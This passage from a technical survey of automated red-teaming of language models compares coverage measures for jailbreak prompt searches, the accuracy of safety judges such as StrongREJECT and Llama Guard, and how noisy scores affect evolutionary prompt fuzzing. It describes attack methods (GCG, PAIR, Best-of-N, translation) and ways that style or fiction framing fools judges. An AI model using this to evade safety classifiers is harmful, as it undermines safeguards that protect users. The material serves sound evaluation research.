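Finer versions of neuron coverage divide each neuron's range into intervals, or measure how the neurons in a layer vary together. They give the fuzzer more new coverage to find but take more memory and computation. Recording how every pair of neurons varies together in a layer of 4,096 neurons requires a table of about 17 million numbers.

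*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. The study added noise to test inputs and found that the altered inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than those that did not. Most of the gain therefore came from the inputs being new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

The measures were better at detecting variety. Coverage rose as expected with a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 test configurations, and with a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide input generation, they got slightly more inputs that caused errors (4.56% more according to their abstract, 3.35% more according to their introduction).

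Earlier critics, who mostly studied image networks, found that some of these measures correlate poorly with a model's quality. Ren and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is useful for checking simple diversity but mostly doesn't help find errors. They looked mainly at ordinary mistakes, such as putting a news story in the wrong category, so their results apply only indirectly to unsafe replies.

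### Measuring only what relates to harm

Wei and colleagues tried to fix this by ignoring most of the model's activity. Their method, RACC, starts with 100 harmful requests, called the calibration set. It records the model's internal state for each request in layers near the middle of the network, and uses a standard statistical method to find the 64 directions in which these states vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation along direction *j* is

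*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ)

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal state for the prompt, μ is the average state over the calibration set, and *v*ⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions in which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold. Others count pairs of directions that are active together, or clusters of similar states that the prompts reach.

Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful requests, added different kinds of prompts, and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives averages over the three models for requests from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests:

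| Prompts added | Rise in five neuron measures | Rise in six RACC measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Rephrased copies of existing requests | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the added prompts were harmless, so a search that maximized it could easily move away from unsafe behaviour. RACC is an improvement because it changed little when the added prompts were harmless or were rephrased copies.

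However, RACC was much worse at separating successful jailbreaks from harmful requests in general. On Vicuna, one of the models, both kinds of prompt raised RACC coverage by 7.6%. This makes sense because RACC measures the model's internal state for the prompt, not the reply, so a refused request can score as high as a successful one.

RACC takes fairly little compute, since it needs neither a full reply nor a judge, and its value should vary little between repeats. But the tester needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial providers generally don't offer. RACC also depends on its calibration set. It would probably miss the assistant's weakness involving the word "umbrella" because the calibration requests are about harm rather than forbidden words.

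### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

Some prompt searches define coverage by the kinds of prompts they have tried. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does this with *quality-diversity search*, which looks for the best example of each kind instead of the best overall. Its archive is a grid of risk categories by attack styles, with one prompt in each cell.

In each round, the system picks a stored prompt and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the system keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer. Each new prompt competes only with the one in its own cell, so an early success can't push out every other approach.

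AFL similarly picks a fast, short input for each branch and spends most of its effort on those inputs. But a branch records what the program did with the input, while an archive cell records what the tester asked for, so a prompt can fill a new cell without causing new behaviour in the target model.

The umbrella grammar from earlier shows the difference. Its three requests and three formats make a grid of nine cells. The eight prompts tested in the first generation fill six of them:

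| | List | Poem | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people carry in the rain | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | empty |
| A wet street | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | empty |
| What to pack for April | 1 of 5 | empty | 0 of 5 |

Each number counts the replies to a cell's best prompt that contained the forbidden word. Two-thirds of the cells are full, but only a third contain a prompt that ever got the assistant to use the word. The same six cells would be full even if the assistant had never used it.

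Such an archive takes almost no extra work for a prompt grammar, because each prompt's saved derivation already shows which cell it belongs to. The archive keeps the two strongest combinations apart, whereas relearning with independent slots mixes them. Half of the filled cells hold prompts that failed, so it would be better for the tester to relearn only from cells with at least one success and to use the empty cells to decide what to try next.

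### Coverage of written policies

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure coverage by the safety policies that a model can be made to break. They use the 14 categories of unsafe content from Llama Guard, such as violent crimes and privacy violations, and count a policy as covered if the attack success rate for it is above 10%. With *P* policies and *L* languages,

coverage = (number of policy–language pairs with a success rate above 10%) / (*P* × *L*)

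In their main tests, which used only English, a language model wrote 20,000 prompts for each policy. The target model answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if Llama Guard 3 classified all five replies as unsafe. Successful prompts also had to differ enough from one another in wording, so that a search couldn't raise its score by making tiny changes to one prompt.

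This measure is directly linked to failures, to the extent that the judge is right, but it is expensive. It takes 100,000 replies per policy, or 1.4 million for all 14, which would cost about $7,800 with Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at the prices used earlier.

Policy coverage is also too coarse to guide a search from one generation to the next. A policy with a success rate of 9% counts the same as one with no successes, although 9% of 20,000 prompts is 1,800, so a policy that is not covered is not necessarily safe. Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B both had coverage of 64.3%, or 9 of the 14 policies, while their average success rates were 21.1% and 19.8%.

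Policy coverage is more useful for dividing effort between policies. One experiment suggests that training on successful prompts for other policies could help a search start on a policy where it has had little success. Hu and colleagues trained their prompt-writing model on successful prompts for the nine covered policies. Success rates rose two- to fourfold, both on those policies and on policies for which the model had seen no successful examples. Llama Guard scored both the training prompts and the results, so part of the rise could come from prompts that fool the judge.

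### Scores for partial progress

A graded score comes closest to what coverage does for the `BUG!` program, because it can reward a prompt before it fully succeeds. One way to get such a score is to count how many of five replies to a prompt the judge labels positive, as Hu and colleagues do. This is much like the fitness in the umbrella example, but every prompt still scores zero until the first positive reply.

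The other way is to have the judge rate how unsafe each reply is. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, uses a five-point scale where 1 is an outright refusal and 3 or more counts as harmful. The search can then build on a prompt whose reply is rated 2, before any prompt has produced a harmful reply.

However, the search may favor the wrong prompts. In the `BUG!` program, an input must get the first character right to cause the crash. A prompt that gets a slightly more helpful refusal is not necessarily a step toward one that gets an unsafe reply. For instance, a model might explain its refusals at greater length when the user is polite, and the grammar would then evolve toward polite prompts.

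Averaging the ratings can also put prompts in the wrong order. Suppose one prompt gets five replies rated 2, and another gets four outright refusals, each rated 1, and one reply rated 5. The first prompt ranks higher, with an average of 2.0 against 1.8, although only the second produced an unsafe reply. It is safer to rank prompts by their share of unsafe replies and use the average rating only to break ties. The ratings would then guide the search mainly in the early generations, when nearly every prompt has produced no unsafe replies.

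If the judge already reads every reply, asking for a rating instead of a yes or no takes almost no extra computation. The rating varies more than code coverage does, because both the reply and the judge's rating of it can change when the same prompt is repeated. Its usefulness also depends on how reliable the judge is.

### Variety can grow without new weaknesses

Hu and colleagues also measured variety separately from policy coverage, by counting the distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. The table compares four versions of their system on Llama 3.1 8B:

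| Version | Policies covered | Average attack success rate | Distinct topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Basic, told to avoid the topics of earlier successes | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 |
| Fine-tuned on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Fine-tuned on a more varied selection | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

In both pairs, the more varied version found more topics but covered one fewer policy. This can still be worthwhile, since Hu and colleagues count only topics with successful prompts, and a developer may want varied examples for safety training. But the topic count can overstate the number of separate weaknesses. If one phrasing works on 50 topics, the count goes up by 50, even though a single fix might stop them all.

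The other measures of variety don't require any successes. The comparison below shows which measures could rise during a search in which every reply was safe:

| Measure | What the tester needs | Could it rise if every reply were safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The model's activations | Yes |
| RACC | The model's internal states and a calibration set | Yes |
| Full cells in an archive | A label for each prompt | Yes |
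| Average harm rating | A judge | Yes |
| Topics among successful prompts | A judge and a way to group topics | Only through judge errors |
| Policy coverage | A judge and thousands of replies per policy | Only through judge errors |

A tester can use the first three to avoid sending near-copies of the same prompt, but a rise in any of them is not evidence that the target model has another weakness. The last two provide such evidence only if the judge's verdicts are correct.

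## How often judges are wrong about attack results

Whether a verdict is right depends on the question the judge was asked, and red-teaming studies ask different questions. They may ask whether the model refused, whether it did what the request asked, whether the response would help someone who wanted to cause harm, or whether the information in it is correct.

*h4rm3l* counted an agreement to write malicious software as harmful even when no code followed. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also assessed whether the model tried to comply and ignored whether the result would work. A judge that looks for practical help could mark the same responses as failed attacks without making a mistake.

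### Responses that comply but don't help

This difference can greatly change a success rate. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from just translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the responses they got were mostly incoherent or empty.

They built a judge called StrongREJECT, which gives every refusal a score of zero and scores the other responses by quality:

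score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model rates how specific and how convincing a response is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. This measures usefulness much better than checking for a refusal does, but a convincing response can still be false.

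To test the judge, five people rated each of 1,361 responses, which came from 17 attacks on four models. Souly and colleagues took the median rating as correct and compared it with the scores from nine judges, including these six. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Judge | Average over- or underrating | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
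| GPT-4 with a harm-rating prompt | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned version | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column compares how the judge and the people ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means they gave the same order, and a negative value means the judge tended to reverse it, as the search for refusal phrases did. The errors at the bottom of the table are low partly because responses that people rated zero were easy to judge. On responses rated above zero, the average error of StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini was 0.196, compared with 0.077 on all responses.

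Souly and colleagues suspected that a judge can rank attacks backwards because the attacks that stop a model from refusing also make it worse at answering. They applied 37 attacks to requests given to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, and to 171 ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the attack. The attacks that prevented the most refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and lower exam scores from GPT-4o. A search that rewards any response without a refusal can therefore select prompts that merely confuse the target model.

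The problem persists with newer models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a similar translation attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using 50 requests on each of three open models. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. It ranked first among eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

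Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for most responses, so their comparison can't show which judge was most accurate overall. The Qwen3 judge also wasn't always the strictest. For another attack, the success rate was 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge and zero under the classifier.

### Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is the largest of these audits by number of human labels. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. There were five attack methods:

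- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, many times.
- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and optimises it to make an agreeable reply more likely.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's verdicts during the optimisation.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after seeing the target's reply.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly varied versions of the request and selects the response that a judge considers most harmful.

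The small fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT first scored all the responses. People then labelled only those that scored above 0.5, since nearly all the rest would have been refusals or irrelevant text. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the paid labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

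The study compared these labels with those of four other judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the study gives both figures). With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The difficulty of each attack varied by model, so accuracy on one combination was a poor guide to accuracy on another.

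A judge's accuracy can be low only because its threshold for "unsafe" is in the wrong place. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 with GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 with GCG. Moving the threshold can't fix this poor ranking, which is particularly bad for an evolutionary search because the search relies on the judge to rank better prompts higher.

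### What the labelled sample represents

The sample behind these figures left out the easy cases, so they don't show that judges are wrong about half of everything they read. Suppose an attack makes 10,000 attempts and a first judge flags 300. If a second judge is right about 99% of the unflagged responses and 55% of the flagged ones, it is right about 98% of the total. A developer who validates the second judge on all the responses and a red-teamer who reads only the flagged ones can both measure its accuracy correctly and get very different results.

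The first judge had called every response in the balanced sample harmful, so a judge that always agreed with it would be right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Low accuracy could therefore come from sharing the first judge's mistakes as well as from random errors, though the low AUROC shows that JailJudge's scores contained little information beyond the first judge's verdict.

For a search, however, the flagged responses matter most, because relearning draws mainly on them. The study shows the mistakes a judge makes among these selected responses, which is a fairer test of a search's feedback than the judge's accuracy on a typical sample.

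The number of harmless responses in the full set is uncertain because of an error in the paper. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably the wrong way round, since the paper also says that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm. (It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but both pairs of counts add up to 6,642, which is also the number in the abstract and in the conference listing for *A Coin Flip for Safety*.)

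If the counts are right, 78% of the labelled responses that the small StrongREJECT judge had flagged were harmless, even though its ranking of attacks was the closest to people's in the table above. The number of attempts is a better explanation than the labellers' broad definition of harm, since even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms over thousands of tries. The definition can't explain the result, because it counted useless attempts to comply as harmful, which should have produced more harmful labels.

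### More judges and more optimisation

A panel of judges seems like an obvious remedy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much the four judges agreed about a response with a concordance score:

concordance = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges that call the response harmful. The concordance score is 1 if all four agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. The judges were not reliably accurate when concordance was high. On several requests, they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. The average of the judges' scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

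As with PAPILLON's two-stage judge, a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time, so a panel wouldn't have helped much here even with independent errors. The judges also shared errors. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of seven judges on Chinese safety questions, warns that a human review focused on cases where judges disagree can miss the mistakes they share.

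The study also followed several attacks through their optimisation. People did not rate the later responses as steadily more harmful than the early ones, and the judges' accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat. The sample excluded responses the first judge had rejected, so it left out most of the early refusals, as the researchers acknowledge. Optimisation might therefore still have reduced refusals, even if it didn't make the flagged responses more harmful.

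Best-of-N's success rate fell the most when researchers checked the successes the judge had counted. In the study's main example, it would have ranked as the strongest attack on the judge's verdicts alone, but it ranked as the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack.

The researchers also compiled two sets of test cases. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests on which the four judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy rises to 70% on this set, but part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Limiting a search to these requests would also leave weaknesses on other requests untested. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. It should be useful for finding the kinds of responses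 a judge gets wrong, but a judge's accuracy on it will be much lower than on ordinary responses.

### Small judges that miss real successes

False alarms are only half of the problem. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set, where a majority of three people had decided each label:

| Judge | Precision | Share of harmful responses found | Accuracy |
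|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 57% |

The HarmBench classifier did far better here than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where another judge had already counted the responses as successful attacks. Its results here still imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. The three general language models rarely flagged harmless responses but missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. Gao used one simple, untuned prompt for all three, so a better prompt might have helped.

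Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a similar weakness in small judges and traced it to the style of the responses. She gave eight judges the same instructions and the same 900 responses from each of two target models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The judges had to label every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish:

| Judge | Qwen responses: compliance | Qwen responses: not refused | Gemma responses: compliance |
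|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 61.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 54.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% | 18.2% |

The highest compliance rate for the Qwen responses is 25 times the lowest. Agreement figures can hide such differences between judges. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance in the Gemma responses, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because most were refusals and both judges recognised those. A search guided by Llama 3.1 8B would have had no successes to use as feedback.

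The small judges mostly labelled compliance as evasion. Among the Qwen responses that presented their content as fiction, Gemini found 26 cases of compliance. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of these as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all of them as compliance. The instructions listed fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and the small judges seem to have reacted to those signs instead of the content. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both gpt-oss models reason before giving a verdict, which may help them judge the content instead of the style, but Bin Safi didn't test this directly.

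*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the responses in a dataset raised a specialised safety judge's false-negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a set of tests from the research organisation RAND, also found that changes in formatting, wording and length could cause errors. None of the four judges it tested was reliable on every task. A prompt grammar with rules for tone and format changes these same features, so a rule could gain or lose probability because of its effect on the judge.

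A small model may still judge poorly when given a more detailed scoring guide. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used StrongREJECT's instructions with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. On StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses, their average error was between 0.24 and 0.39, compared with 0.077 for GPT-4o mini in the original StrongREJECT study. The small models often scored plain refusals above zero.

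Davis and colleagues also asked the three models for a simple yes-or-no verdict. For one attack on Qwen2 7B, the success rates were 6%, 10% and 88%. Each model had guided its own run of the attack, so the 82-point gap reflects differences in the responses as well as in how the models judged them. Much the same happens in a prompt search, where the judge influences both what the search finds and how many successes are counted.

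Their alternative is to show a model only the response and ask it what request the response would answer. Another call generates five similar but different requests as decoys. The model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy, and the attack counts as successful only if the reconstruction matches the original request better than most of the decoys do. This takes at least seven model calls for a response with real content, but it nearly eliminated false alarms on refusals, where the average error was at most 0.012. It still missed many real successes, with an average error of 0.43 on substantive harmful responses, compared with 0.62 for the yes-or-no judges.

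### Do newer judges do better?

Larger and newer judges generally do better on broad samples. The safety organisation FAR.AI used a panel of three evaluators for its leaderboard of frontier models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel matched 89.0% of 600 human labels, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. These rates imply that about 41% of the responses were harmful, and that when the panel judged a response harmful, it was right about 96% of the time. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the same error rates would make those judgements right only 25% of the time, about the same as for GPTFuzzer's judge.

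Some evidence also suggests that newer judges cope with some difficult responses. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on prompts where it had given different verdicts to two similar models, which the researchers expected to be harder than average. They agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 responses. That is far above the accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but the sample was small, and choosing prompts where two models got different verdicts selects less strongly for judge errors than making thousands of attempts to find a response that the judge will flag.

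A judge can agree with people on most responses and still make errors that mostly go one way. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with them on 90.8%. It flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses but also 43 of the 314 safe ones, often because of their topic, so its precision was 81%. The paper treats its attack success rates as upper bounds and concludes that its defence works at least as well as reported. Treating the rates as upper bounds is reasonable given these errors, but the conclusion about the defence depends on the false-positive rate being similar with and without it.

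Judges differ in the kinds of errors they make. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on longer conversations. The GPT judge raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard but agreed less with the human labels overall. Llama Guard might therefore be better for estimating the total number of failures, while a search that builds on individual successes may benefit from the GPT judge's lower number of false alarms.

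Two judges can also agree on which models are safer without agreeing on which responses are unsafe. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.968 between the model rankings produced by gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and Llama Guard 4. That is good evidence that the two judges would produce similar leaderboards, but a search picks individual prompts, so it needs accurate verdicts on individual responses, which this correlation doesn't measure.

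Running the same judge again is an even weaker check, because a judge with consistent verdicts will usually repeat its mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistently 16 judges repeated their verdicts on general questions, mostly unrelated to safety. Average repeatability was 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98 on both.

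### How far people agree

All these accuracy figures depend on human labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that audits usually treat these labels as the truth without checking them. Taking the median of five ratings, as Souly and colleagues did, reduces the effect of one careless labeller but doesn't help if the instructions are unclear to everyone.

Bin Safi had people label samples from her two sets of responses, using six categories. Where two people labelled the same responses, they agreed on 85% of 40 from the first set and 79% of 38 from the second. Some agreement would occur by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

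kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The values here were 0.80 and 0.70, which are good but still leave considerable disagreement. A judge that matches one person's labels 85% of the time may do about as well as a second person would.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale, where people agreed with only 49% of Gemini's evasion labels in the first set and 43% in the second. When the samples were weighted to represent all 900 responses, compliance was 27% and 28% by the human labels, compared with 17% and 15% by Gemini's labels on the same items. The samples were small, with margins of error of roughly 11 and 15 percentage points, but Gemini, the reference judge, probably still missed a good share of the successes.

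Clearer rules can settle some of these disputes. Bin Safi classified a response as an evasion, not a refusal, if a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it. This rule raised agreement among three judges on the contested responses from 49% to 74%. It also raised the share of responses that Claude Opus 5 counted as something other than a refusal by 8.9 percentage points. The share labelled as compliance barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%, after this and two later corrections. The rule would therefore have changed the measured success rate far more in a study that counts every non-refusal as a success than in one that counts only compliance.

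A judge may not apply a rule just because the rule is in its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standards. A tester with an unusual policy, such as a ban on a harmless topic, should try the judge on responses that the usual rules allow and the new policy forbids. If its verdicts stay the same when the definition changes, the search will target violations of a policy other than the tester's.

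## What scoring errors do to selection and relearning

How much a judge's mistakes mislead the search depends mainly on how rare real successes are and whether the mistakes are spread evenly across the grammar's rules.

### When real successes are rare

With the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured for GPTFuzzer's judge (94.1% true positives and 2.7% false positives), only 26% of judge-positives are real when 1% of replies are unsafe. In 10,000 replies, the judge would flag 94 of the 100 unsafe ones and 268 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Other success rates give very different results:

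| Replies that are really unsafe | Judge-positives in 10,000 replies | Judge-positives that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280 | 3% |
| 1% | 362 | 26% |
| 5% | 728 | 65% |
| 10% | 1,185 | 79% |
| 35% | 3,470 | 95% |

The last row is close to the mix of replies Yu and colleagues used to validate the judge. Real successes outnumber false alarms only when more than 2.8% of replies are unsafe, and a search against a well-defended model may spend its early generations below that rate.

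At a true success rate of 1%, the judge would mark an average of three or four prompts as successes in a generation of 100. In 39% of generations, none of these would be real successes. EvoGFuzz would give each one infinite fitness, so they would outrank every other prompt. Its bonus for complex inputs makes little sense for prompts. If the tester drops it, every other prompt has zero fitness, and the new grammar comes only from these three or four.

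Even so, false alarms don't necessarily push the grammar in the wrong direction. If the judge is equally likely to flag any harmless reply, the rules behind the false alarms are a random sample of the current grammar. Counting those rules roughly reproduces the current probabilities, while the real successes still shift them toward rules that work. The search is slower and more erratic, but it still improves on average.

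### Random error in tournaments

Computer scientists who study evolutionary search call random scoring error *noise*. Eberlein and colleagues took EvoGFuzz's tournaments from a 1995 paper by Miller and Goldberg, *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, which also calculates how much noise slows such tournaments down. If both the true fitness of the candidates and the noise follow normal distributions, the winner of a tournament is better than the average candidate by an expected

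gain = *m* × σ_F² / √(σ_F² + σ_N²)

Here σ_F is the standard deviation of the true fitness, σ_N is that of the noise, and *m* is the average largest value when each competitor gets one draw from a standard normal distribution. For tournaments of ten, *m* is 1.54, so without noise the winner is on average 1.54 standard deviations fitter than the population mean. The gain falls to 1.09 if σ_N equals σ_F, and to 0.69 if σ_N is twice σ_F. Noise reduces the expected gain per generation, but the gain stays above zero.

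This model doesn't cover EvoGFuzz's infinite score. It applies better to a finite score, such as the share of replies flagged.

Averaging several scores for each prompt reduces the noise, with diminishing returns. When the standard deviation of the noise is twice that of the true fitness, averaging five scores raises the gain from 0.69 to 1.15, and averaging 20 raises it only to 1.41.

The tester could instead use the same number of replies to test more prompts. Suppose the tester can collect 500 replies, prompts succeed 10% of the time on average, and a particular rule appears in half of the prompts. If success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, testing 100 prompts five times each estimates the rule's success rate with a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing 500 prompts once each reduces the standard error to 1.9 points.

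Theorists have compared these options on simple test problems. In *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, Goldberg, Deb and Clark derived an equation for how large a population must be to distinguish good parts of a solution from bad ones despite noise. In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) studied a search for a string of *n* ones. A string's score is the number of ones it contains, but random bits may flip before the count.

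A search that makes one changed copy per generation becomes extremely slow if scoring errors occur much more often than once in every *n*/log *n* generations. A search that makes a number of copies proportional to log *n* in each generation can tolerate errors in a constant share of its evaluations, and its running time still grows at the same rate as without errors.

Repeating each evaluation more times can even slow the search down. On another test problem, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, proved that increasing the number of repeats first reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial, then made it exponential again. They also constructed cases where no fixed number of repeats works but a larger population does, and a case where the search has to adapt the number of repeats as it runs. These problems are artificial,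 so the results don't establish how many replies a red-teamer should collect.

### Lucky winners

Random error also distorts the scores of the prompts that a search selects. A prompt that works 40% of the time will succeed in five out of five trials about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ = 0.0102). If a search tests 1,000 such prompts five times each, about ten will get perfect scores. If it also tests ten prompts that work 95% of the time, about eight of those will get perfect scores too. More than half of the roughly 18 prompts with perfect scores would then fail 60% of the time.

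This happens even with a perfect judge, because the target model's replies vary by chance. Scoring the prompt again on new replies corrects the error, since the earlier luck doesn't affect them. But a search that stores a winner with its original score never corrects it. Antipov and colleagues re-score the current best string in every generation because one lucky score could otherwise block the search for a long time by making every later candidate look worse. A pool or archive of prompts with saved scores has the same weakness.

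Luck can also change the grammar permanently. Suppose two alternatives for a slot work equally well and each has a probability of 0.5. If the fuzzer relearns from 15 selected prompts, chance alone will typically move these probabilities by about 13 percentage points. The next generation starts from the new values, which have no tendency to return to 0.5. Without mutation, one alternative disappears after about 21 generations on average. Selecting 150 prompts instead of 15 extends the average to about 208 generations.

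This is *genetic drift*, also called selection noise in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025). Eberlein and colleagues added mutation to EvoGFuzz to limit this drift. If a learned grammar strongly favours one alternative, a tester should therefore rerun the search from the start before concluding that the alternative matters.

### Why cautious updates tolerate noise

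A fuzzer that relearns a grammar is an *estimation-of-distribution algorithm*, a search that generates candidates from probabilities and then uses the candidates' scores to update them. Theory suggests that such methods can tolerate a lot of random scoring error if each update is small.

The standard example is the *compact genetic algorithm*, which learns a probability for each bit of a string. In each step, it generates two strings and compares their scores. Wherever the strings differ, it moves that bit's probability by 1/*K* toward the winner's bit. If *K* is 100 and the probability is 0.50, one comparison changes it to 0.51 or 0.49, so a wrong comparison does little harm.

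According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), this algorithm can find a string of ones under normally distributed noise of any variance. More noise requires smaller steps, but the running time grows only polynomially with the variance. Many ordinary evolutionary algorithms can't match this, because they keep or discard a candidate outright based on a noisy score.

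Small steps also delay genetic drift. The same survey shows that if a bit has no effect on the score, its probability typically stays near the starting value for about *K*² steps, or 10,000 steps if *K* is 100.

EvoGFuzz updates its probabilities much less cautiously. It discards the old ones in each generation, so one false alarm among 15 selected prompts of equal size can change a probability by seven percentage points. The theory can only help if the tester also limits how much each generation can change the grammar.

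The theory also assumes that errors are independent. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) describes the usual model, in which every evaluation gets a new random error, even when the algorithm scores the same candidate twice. This model doesn't fit a judge well, because a judge scoring the same reply again often gives the same verdict, even when it is wrong.

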